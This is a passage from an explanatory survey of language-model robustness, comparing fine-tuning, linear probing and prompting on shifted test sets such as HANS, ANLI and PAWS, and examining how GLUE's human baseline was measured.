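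Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks of this kind. If the pretrained features are good enough and the new inputs vary in directions missing from the training data, the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training. The head must get close to the ideal head to do well in the missing directions. But the head and the features change together, so moving the head that far distorts the features of the training inputs and causes errors there instead. The bound grows with the distance between the starting head and the ideal head, and a random head usually starts far away.

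Linear probing avoids the distortion, but when the pretrained features are imperfect, it cannot improve them, so fine-tuning fits the training distribution better. Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there.

They tested these predictions on ten image distribution shifts. For one, they trained the models on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects. Another used CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that closely copies the original CIFAR-10 test set.

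| Method | In-distribution average | OOD average, ten shifts | Sketches to other pictures | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Training only the head beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were the test sets designed to match the original ones, as the theory predicts. Stopping fine-tuning early did not help much. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point using out-of-distribution scores, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and training only the head averaged 67.1%. With a weaker pretrained network, whose features were worse, fine-tuning did better than training only the head, both in and out of distribution.

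Measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of new inputs by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that the features of familiar inputs move more, but in its linear model the features in missing directions do not move at all. In the real network, the features of new inputs moved nearly as far as those of familiar ones. Training the head first cut both distances to about a twentieth, which is stronger evidence that a bad starting head causes much of the change.

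### Training the head first in language models

Later work on language models found smaller or less consistent benefits. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head*, a 2022 paper, argues that training the head alone may not produce a good head when the pretraining task is very different from the new one, as is often the case for language models, which are pretrained to predict words. The paper's variant trains the head along with 1–4% of the network's weights, then fine-tunes the whole network, starting from the trained head and the original weights.

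*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports more encouraging results, including for models trained on Amazon reviews and tested on other sentiment datasets. Training the head before fine-tuning made the models more robust to the new data than ordinary fine-tuning did, and generally changed their features less.

Juneja and colleagues trained only BERT's head on MNLI before fine-tuning the whole network, but this remedy barely changed its accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. The runs did become more alike, and the models no longer fell into two distinct groups.

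This would make sense if failures on HANS have a different cause from feature distortion. Training the head first protects features that would otherwise change to fit a poorly initialized head. But the head learns from the same MNLI labels as the rest of the network, and those labels reward the overlap shortcut whether or not the features are protected.

### The same model with the same examples

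A fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting should change only the method. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier studies changed several things at once. One compared GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, with a version of RoBERTa 500 times smaller, trained on a full dataset. In the question-answering study by Awadalla and colleagues, the prompted models had up to 175 billion weights, while the fine-tuned ones had at most 1.5 billion.

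Mosbach and colleagues tested seven OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion weights and identical pretraining data. Each model got 16 labelled examples from MNLI or from RTE, the smaller inference dataset, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples. They left out MNLI's neutral pairs so that both datasets had two labels. They tested out-of-distribution performance on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

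The fine-tuning was pattern-based. The model read the premise and the hypothesis followed by a question mark, and training raised the probability of the correct next word, "Yes" or "No". This method doesn't add a randomly initialized classification head, which could distort the pretrained features. The table shows how many percentage points higher fine-tuning scored than prompting on HANS with models of the same size.

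| Model size (weights) | Gain with MNLI examples | Gain with RTE examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +1 | +2 |
| 2.7 billion | +1 | +3 |
| 6.7 billion | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | 0 | −2 |

Fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting at two model sizes and did about as well at the others. The results were similar for Pythia, a second family of models, where fine-tuning matched prompting at one size and beat it by two to eight points at four others.

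Comparing a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one can misleadingly favor prompting. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points but lost to the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model by three points.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning outperforms prompting in the largest OPT model, but the bottom row of the table does not support this. The discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers chose among the versions saved during training. They used the version that was most accurate in-distribution for the table, but the one that did best on the out-of-distribution test for their main plots. A user would not normally have out-of-distribution results to choose by, but in one experiment, 50 random examples from HANS were enough to identify the versions that generalised well.

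Larger models also became more accurate on HANS as the number of training examples rose to 128, while the smallest models' accuracy stayed low. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports the opposite trend for a version of RoBERTa with 350 million weights. With one set of prompts, the model scored around 62% on HANS before fine-tuning and below 55% after pattern-based fine-tuning on 512 examples. A regularisation penalty on the weights during fine-tuning reduced the problem on other challenge sets.

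Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. If they are right, the difference is evidence against the first step of the GPT-3 argument, because it was the smaller models that learned the shortcut.

Their experiments do not settle the larger question, though, because they used at most 128 examples, while the GPT-3 paper was concerned with fine-tuning on thousands or more. The prompted models were also weak. Even the 30-billion-parameter model averaged only 71.4% on MNLI itself, where guessing gives about 50%, and it did well on HANS in only four of ten runs. On a third task, recognising duplicate questions, most models did no better than always giving the most common answer, whether they were fine-tuned or prompted. GPT-4o's 82% on HANS without any examples suggests that prompting works much better in more capable models. The study does establish that the earlier evidence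 against fine-tuning came partly from comparing models of different sizes.

### New facts in the weights or in the prompt

People also fine-tune models to teach them new facts, but prompting has a clearer advantage for this purpose. A model fine-tuned on a sentence such as "B's mother is A" often cannot name A's child, a failure known as the reversal curse. The same model can usually answer if the sentence is in its prompt.

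Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They invented facts that could not have been in its pretraining data, and either fine-tuned the model on them or put the whole training set into its prompt. For the largest datasets, they included only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because very long prompts made the model perform worse and many facts appeared more than once.

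| Dataset | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples linking names to descriptions | Name the person from the description, after training with the name first | Fine-tuning near 0%, prompting near 100% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", ten examples of each | Choose the correct reversed comparison | Prompting somewhat better |
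| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 pairs of premises | Choose the valid conclusion | Fine-tuning above chance, prompting much better |
| Nonsense encyclopedia | 2,200 short documents about 110 categories | Reversals, syllogisms and questions about barely described categories | Prompting moderately better overall, hardly at all on the barely described categories |

The nonsense words in the encyclopedia replaced real ones, so its facts had the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects. The researchers also chose wrong answers that were true of something else in the dataset, so that a model could not pick the right answer just because it looked familiar.

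The near-zero score on the celebrities is worse than chance, since each question had four names to choose from and guessing would give 25%. In training, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while others' names sometimes came after. The fine-tuned model always favored a name it had seen after a description, whichever description it was completing. It had learned a shortcut from the training data, based on which names come second, and this outweighed any information it had about the person.

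Although fine-tuning failed at some reversals, it did better than chance on those in the encyclopedia, possibly because other facts also helped the model infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can use both facts to connect eagles with birds.

Prompting also had weaknesses. It worked less well in the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. In a preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure, prompting was better when there were few examples, but only fine-tuning improved steadily with more examples.

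Lampinen and colleagues propose using prompting to improve the fine-tuning data. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, the model could infer that zax are shorter than trillips. They also put the whole training set into the prompt, along with one document from it, and asked for all the inferences that followed from that document. Then they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data.

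With the extra data, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on the celebrities and often better on the other datasets. The extra data also helped the smaller model. The training set already implied every fact in the inferences, so the gain came from stating them explicitly. Producing the inferences takes extra computation before training, but users then do not need to put all the documents into every prompt.

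These results are compatible with those of Mosbach and colleagues, because the two studies tested different abilities. To pass HANS, a model has to apply one rule to new sentences, and pretraining may already have given it most of what it needs. To answer a reversed question, it has to retrieve a specific new fact from a cue that never led to that fact in training. Lampinen and colleagues tested only two Gemini models, but earlier studies had found the reversal curse in several models.

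### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

Models fine-tuned on narrow data sometimes generalise beyond it. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion weights each on abstract puzzles, such as continuing a number sequence or finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula. The training examples included step-by-step solutions written by larger models. After training, accuracy rose by as much as 14.6 points on problems in ordinary language, including detective stories and claims to fact-check.

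Puzzles about logical formulas are very narrow training data and have almost no surface resemblance to detective stories. Yet models trained on them improved more on the ordinary-language problems, on average, than models trained on the other puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that narrow fine-tuning makes models worse elsewhere. A likely reason for the improvement is that a worked solution, unlike a label, shows the model a method it can use on other problems.

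Of the two larger models, the Llama model solved only 33% of the logic puzzles and the Qwen model solved 82%. Models trained on the Qwen solutions did better on further puzzles, but those trained on the Llama solutions had the highest averages on ordinary-language problems, even though Cao and colleagues had not removed the wrong solutions. The trained models may have learned how to set out a problem more than they learned correct deductions.

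Fine-tuning can still be the better choice when the test data resembles the training data. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights for medical tasks in Italian. On average, it scored 9.2 points higher than a model from the same family with 32 billion weights that was prompted with four examples. This average covers tasks for which the small model had training data, so it shows an in-distribution advantage but doesn't measure robustness.

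### Shortcuts learned from a prompt

Solved examples in a prompt also act as a small training set, and a model can learn the wrong rule from them. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winning entries, Hindsight Neglect, gave models correct but misleading examples.

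Each item describes a bet and its outcome, and the task is to decide whether the person was right to take the bet. The right answer depends on the expected value, which is the average gain or loss over many such bets. The prompt begins with ten solved examples. The table shows two of them and a test question, with the expected values worked out.

| Item | Chance of losing | Chance of winning | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision? |
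|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved example | 91% to lose $900 | 9% to win $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| Solved example | 30% to lose $5 | 70% to win $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Test question | 94% to lose $50 | 6% to win $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In all ten examples, the people who took good bets won and those who took bad bets lost. The examples fit both the intended rule and a simpler one, that a bet was right if it paid off. In each test question, the outcome goes against the odds, so the two rules give different answers. The task itself is clear to people, who agreed with the official answer on every item in a sample of at least 50.

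Small models answered roughly at random. Many larger ones did worse than random, because they were capable enough to pick up the simpler rule and apply it consistently. This closely matches the first step of the GPT-3 argument. Both involve an expressive model and very narrow data, but here the model's weights did not change.

Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. It also recovered in Google's largest PaLM models. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model works out the real task from the wording of the question and relies less on the examples. So reliance on shortcuts need not steadily rise or fall with model size, whether the examples are in a prompt or in a training set.

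Leaving out the solved examples avoids this problem, but Brown and colleagues noted that a model given only an instruction could still rely on spurious correlations common throughout its pretraining data. Another task from the contest, Memo Trap, exploits such correlations. It asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavy". Larger models were generally more likely to choose the familiar ending, "fonder", despite the instruction. GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

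## One model on many out-of-distribution test sets

Mosbach and colleagues measured generalisation on one part of HANS, and many other studies rely on a single out-of-distribution test set. Boglioni and colleagues examined whether a good result on one such set predicts good results on others. They fine-tuned each model on one inference dataset and tested it on seven others.

### Seven test sets for each model

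The models came from two open families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion weights) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). Each was fine-tuned three times on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. The fine-tuning was pattern-based, with "Yes" and "No" as the answers, as in the study by Mosbach and colleagues.

To save computation, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. If *W* is a pretrained matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

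$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

Training changes only *A* and *B*, and the rank *r* is small. For example, if *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

| Test set | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|
| MNLI or SNLI, whichever the model did not train on | The source of the text (ten genres or photo captions) |
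| SciTail | The text comes from science exam questions |
| WNLI | The answer depends on what a pronoun refers to |
| RTE | A general entailment set from a different source |
| HANS | Word overlap is misleading in half the pairs |
| ANLI | People wrote the hypotheses to fool earlier models |
| PAWS | The sentences share most of their words, and the task is to spot paraphrases |

Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral pairs, because datasets differ in how they apply that label. Guessing therefore gives 50% throughout. These are the average scores of four of the models after training on 128 SNLI examples:

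| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | RTE | WNLI | HANS | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 70.7% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 53.0% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6% | 70.7% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 61.8% | 56.3% | 64.6% |
| OLMo2 13B | 80.4% | 61.4% | 54.7% | 55.8% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 70.9% | 73.9% | 66.7% | 65.4% | 69.6% |

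OPT 30B scored 96.1% on new SNLI pairs and 86.0% on MNLI, but no better than chance on PAWS. Whether it looks robust therefore depends on the test set, and so does how it compares with other models. OPT 30B is 16 points ahead of OLMo2 32B on SciTail but 20 points behind it on PAWS.

Larger models did not always do better. OLMo2 13B scored below the 7B model on all seven new sets after training on SNLI, and on six of the seven after training on MNLI. It also did worse on the training distribution, so it had probably learned less from the training examples.

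Going from 32 to 128 SNLI examples raised OPT 30B's accuracy from 75.8% to 96.1% on SNLI and from 62.5% to 86.0% on MNLI, but its PAWS accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 53.0%.

The averages also hide large differences between runs. After training on MNLI, OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI, with a spread of 24.8 points. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one of the three runs must have scored about 54% or less.

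### Partial correlation

During fine-tuning, accuracy on most test sets tends to rise simply because the model is learning the task. Two sets can therefore look closely related even if they measure different things. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect by computing partial correlations between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. For each pair of test sets, they took three steps:

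1. Fit a curve that predicts accuracy on each test set from in-distribution accuracy.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy at every checkpoint, which leaves a residual.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

If $s_t$ is the in-distribution accuracy at checkpoint *t*, $s_t^A$ the accuracy on test set A and $f^A$ the fitted curve, then

$$e_t^A = s_t^A - f^A(s_t), \qquad \rho^{A,B} = \mathrm{corr}(e^A, e^B)$$

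The residual is similar to effective robustness, but it compares a checkpoint with other checkpoints of the same model rather than with other models, so differences in model size and pretraining don't affect the comparison.

This example fits straight lines to five invented checkpoints. The least-squares lines are 65 + 0.5(*s* − 75) for test set A and 60 + 0.3(*s* − 75) for test set B.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | A: actual | A: predicted | A: residual | B: actual | B: predicted | B: residual |
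|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56 | 55 | +1 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 2 | 65 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 58 | 57 | +1 |
| 3 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| 4 | 85 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 60 | 63 | −3 |
| 5 | 95 | 74 | 75 | −1 | 69 | 66 | +3 |

The actual accuracies on A and B have a correlation of +0.81. The residuals average zero, so their correlation is

$$\rho^{A,B} = \frac{1 - 2 + 0 - 6 - 3}{\sqrt{10 \times 24}} = \frac{-10}{15.5} \approx -0.65$$

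Both accuracies improve with training, but checkpoints that do unusually well on A tend to do unusually badly on B.

In the real data, the sign of the partial correlation varied between pairs of test sets, and the same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size, model family or training dataset. They mainly used flexible curves, but using straight lines instead made little difference.

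A claim that a method improves generalisation therefore needs support from several test sets. For example, choosing the saved checkpoint that does best on a sample of HANS might also raise accuracy on PAWS for one model but lower it for another.

The correlations are weaker evidence than the accuracies. The OPT models trained on 128 SNLI examples averaged between 48.6% and 53.0% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. When a model performs close to chance on two sets, its residuals are mostly noise, so the lack of a pattern in the correlations may partly reflect how little these models had learned.

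The study covers only inference, with at most 128 training examples and models of up to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning on a full dataset might give steadier results. The researchers also checked whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining, but most of these checks were inconclusive.

### Two wider surveys

Two earlier surveys fine-tuned models on full datasets and covered more tasks. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned 19 models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. Out-of-distribution scores averaged 20% lower than in-distribution scores.

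They also gave people instructions and a few examples from the original task, then had them label 1,000 items from each new dataset. The best model was ELECTRA-large, a pretrained network about the size of BERT-large.

| Training task | New test data | People | ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | New MNLI genres, SNLI, SICK | 84.1 | 76.9 |
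| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | NewsQA | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| RTE (inference) | SciTail, HANS | 86.5 (provisional) | 78.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | QQP, Twitter | 79.3 (provisional) | 70.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | MRPC, Twitter | 78.5 (provisional) | 77.2 |
| STS-B (similarity) | SICK | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | A new grammar test | 59.0 | 37.9 |
| Average | | 80.1 | 74.6 |

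Yang and colleagues conclude that models lag well behind people on new data. But CoLA and the three tasks with provisional human scores account for almost nine tenths of people's average lead of 5.5 points. On the other four tasks, people lead by an average of only 1.2 points. The paper's introduction gives a different human average, 81.3.

People also averaged seven points lower on the new data than on GLUE, while ELECTRA-large averaged 14.6 points lower. Roughly half of the model's drop may therefore come from harder items or less consistent labels.

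In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked which popular robustness tests still caused problems for models. They collected 101 pairings of a training set with a test set from recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models ranging from 60 million to 13 billion weights. In 14 pairings, at least one model scored over 90% in-distribution and at most three points lower on the out-of-distribution test set. The researchers argue that further work on these 14 pairings is unlikely to reveal much about robustness.

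Other test sets remained difficult. Among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, the best score was 49.6% on the last part of ANLI and 50.9% on a version of PAWS built from duplicate questions. On HANS, the best score was 98.9% for lexical overlap pairs but about 70% for each of the other two types. The two surveys agree that sentiment classifiers transfer well to new reviews and that paraphrase models transfer poorly. Averaging over tasks hides this difference.

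Models with high scores could still make basic errors, even on text from a familiar source. All the models that Gupta and colleagues trained to recognise duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test, but one scored as low as 51% on a set of simple tests of skills such as handling negation. Larger models generally did better on these simple tests, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score.

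Better training data seemed to help. Gupta and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, an inference dataset they considered higher in quality. The model scored only 78.3% in-distribution, but its accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS.

### ANLI and newer models

For *Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write test items to fool a model that responded to each attempt. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit them. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

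In one example, the passage says that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are used in hand-to-hand combat. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the writer meant as a contradiction. The model predicted entailment. Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer, and the other chose neutral.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process.

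| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Items that fooled it and passed checking | RoBERTa after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 73.8% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 48.9% |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to guides | 8.6% | 44.4% |

Each test set contains only items that fooled the model its writers were targeting and passed checking. BERT was the target in the first round, so its score of 0% there is a product of the method, as Bowman's criticism of such tests would suggest. Its scores on later rounds are more informative, because those writers were trying to fool RoBERTa. BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 28.9% on the second round and 28.8% on the third, below the 33% expected from guessing, so the two models evidently shared many weaknesses.

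Newer general-purpose models do much better without being fine-tuned on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models in November 2026, with these results on the unaltered items:

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning (400 items per task) | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
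| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |

A version of RoBERTa fine-tuned partly on ANLI averaged 56.1%, and six of the eight models beat it without that training. The table leaves out the strongest models available at the time, and every model except Grok answered without reasoning first, so it is not a good guide to the limits of current AI.

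Adding solved examples to the prompt can raise the scores further. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) added 24 short examples, which raised Gemma 3 27B's F1 on the third round alone, averaged over the three labels, from 60.0 to 66.8. This prompt scored best of the several they tried, so the result may slightly overstate the gain.

A model can score low on MNLI without reasoning badly. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports some ambiguity about the right label in all 40 of the MNLI errors it examined from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The same model did not exceed 70% on the third round of ANLI, even with solved examples.

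### Test data seen during pretraining

Each of these test sets comes from a different process *Q* than the fine-tuning data *P*, but it may still appear, with its gold labels, on a web page in the pretraining text. A high score could then reflect memory instead of generalisation. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination.

A prompted model has no *P*, so "out-of-distribution" can only mean different from its pretraining data. Most developers do not publish that data, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define the term for such models.

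Overlap between test items and training data is hard to interpret, even when the training data is public. A model might have seen only the premise, both sentences, or both sentences with the label, and only the label directly reveals the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo 2's pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found text from about 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, compared with 21% for MNLI, but from only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses. The model had therefore seen many of the Wikipedia passages used in ANLI, but probably few complete items. This partly fills a gap in the study by Boglioni and colleagues, who used OLMo 2 but found a direct search impractical.

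Indirect checks for memorisation can give false alarms. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to recover it, since success might mean the model had memorised the item. It recovered 43–70% of the words in the sentence-pair tasks, but many of those words also appeared in the other sentence, where the model could copy them. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%.

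Madaan and colleagues tested whether contamination raises scores. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, so they could search the pretraining data for runs of eight words from each test item. They then compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on items with little or no overlap. The difference was negligible for MNLI and SNLI. Almost every ANLI item had some overlap, so too few clean items remained for the strictest comparison to be reliable.

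Writing new items after a model's training data ends avoids the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two language models write 148 new pairs without the usual word cues, and all eight of the other models they tested scored at least 93%. These pairs were much easier than ANLI, however, because they weren't selected to fool a model and the researchers kept only those with undisputed labels.

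## GLUE: how the human score was measured and passed

In June 2019, a model passed the human score on GLUE. Even on GLUE's own data, it is less clear than it seems that the model did better than people, because the comparison depends on how Nangia and Bowman obtained the human score and how GLUE combines nine tasks into one number.

### Nine tasks and one average

Wang and colleagues designed GLUE to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another, so they included several tasks with little training data. In every task, a model reads one or two English sentences and gives a label or a rating.

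| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Test examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 1,400 | Two correlations with human ratings |
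| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on familiar and new genres |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

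Any kind of system can enter. Researchers upload their system's predictions to a website that holds the test labels. They can do this at most twice a day, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test data.

GLUE's overall score is the plain average of the nine task scores. If a task has two measures, its score is the average of the two. WNLI counts as much as QQP, although QQP has about 2,700 times as many test examples. WNLI has 146 test examples, so each one is worth 100/(146 × 9), or 0.076 points of the overall score.

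The scores also mean different things on different tasks. CoLA's Matthews correlation is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers. If *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of good and bad sentences that someone judges correctly, *FP* the number of bad sentences they accept and *FN* the number of good ones they reject, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

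Suppose that 70% of the sentences are good, and a reader correctly judges 85% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. The correlation is 0.67, which GLUE would show as 67. A reader with fairly good judgement can therefore score in the sixties on CoLA.

### Five votes per item

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers and trained them briefly for each task. Workers read short instructions and labelled 20 examples, five to a page, with a button that revealed the correct answers. They needed to score 65% to qualify for the main task, but they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones, so this threshold screened out very little.

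The instructions used everyday terms. For CoLA, whose sentences come from linguistics books and articles, workers had to decide from a sentence's fluency whether a native English speaker had said it.

The researchers then drew 500 random test items for each task, or 145 for WNLI, and had five workers label each item. They used the majority vote as the human answer. On about 2% of the MNLI items, two labels tied, and the researchers chose the label more common in the development data. For STS-B, they averaged the five ratings.

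They compared the results with those of the larger BERT and BigBird. BigBird, also called MT-DNN, is Microsoft's version of BERT, fine-tuned on all the sentence-pair tasks together. For tasks with two measures, the table gives their average.

| Task | People | BERT | BigBird | People's lead over BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | +1.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | +2.2 |
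| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 | −6.1 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 | +3.4 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 | −11.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 | +4.7 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | −4.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | +8.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | +30.8 |
| Average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | +3.2 |

People did better on six tasks and worse on three. Their lower scores on those three are surprising. For example, recognising that two questions mean the same thing is not obviously harder than inference, where people led comfortably.

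### The unwritten rules of Quora question pairs

On QQP, both models beat people by about 9 points on accuracy and 13 on F1. Better language understanding probably doesn't explain this, because much weaker models had also beaten people. The simplest network Wang and colleagues trained in 2018, a recurrent network with only its word vectors pretrained, scored 81.7% on accuracy and 61.4 on F1, compared with 80.4% and 59.5 for people. It scored only about 70% on MNLI.

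QQP's labels follow a convention that is hard to work out from a few examples. In each of the following two pairs, one question is a narrower version of the other. QQP counts "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as the same question. But it counts a question about free university education for Indians in Europe as different from one about free education for Indians in any country.

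Nangia and Bowman did not have the dataset's labeling instructions and could not find a concise rule that matched its labels. Their workers learned from 20 examples, while the models trained on 364,000.

To look into this, they rescored people and BERT on only the items that all five workers had labeled the same way. These items should be clearer under the workers' instructions.

| Task | People's lead over BERT, all items | People's lead over BERT, unanimous items |
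|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| SST-2 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| MRPC | −3.8 | +1.1 |
| STS-B | +5.6 | +7.8 |
| QQP | −10.7 | −3.5 |
| MNLI | +6.1 | +5.3 |
| QNLI | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| RTE | +23.5 | +24.4 |
| WNLI | +30.8 | +38.2 |
| Average | +6.6 | +10.2 |

Nangia and Bowman take the large shifts on MRPC and QQP as evidence that imprecise guidelines had lowered the human scores. The shifts alone are weak evidence for that, because the workers' own answers determine which items are kept. Suppose that five workers each get 80% of two-label items right and err independently. Their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time, but on items where all five agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. A model that scores 95% on both sets would go from slightly ahead of them to almost five points behind, even if every label were clear.

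The errors that remain are better evidence. If the workers' mistakes were only slips, all five would rarely make the same one. But their unanimous answer disagreed with the gold label on 10.6% of QQP items and 9.8% of MRPC items, compared with about 1% on MNLI. The workers evidently shared an idea of what makes two sentences equivalent that differed from the one used in QQP and MRPC.

### BERT with 500 examples

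Nangia and Bowman also tried to bring BERT closer to the workers' position by fine-tuning it on less data.

| Task | People | BERT, all training data | BERT, 5,000 examples | BERT, 1,000 examples | BERT, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 87.4 (all 3,700) | 81.4 | 77.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 62.4 |
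| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 37.2 |
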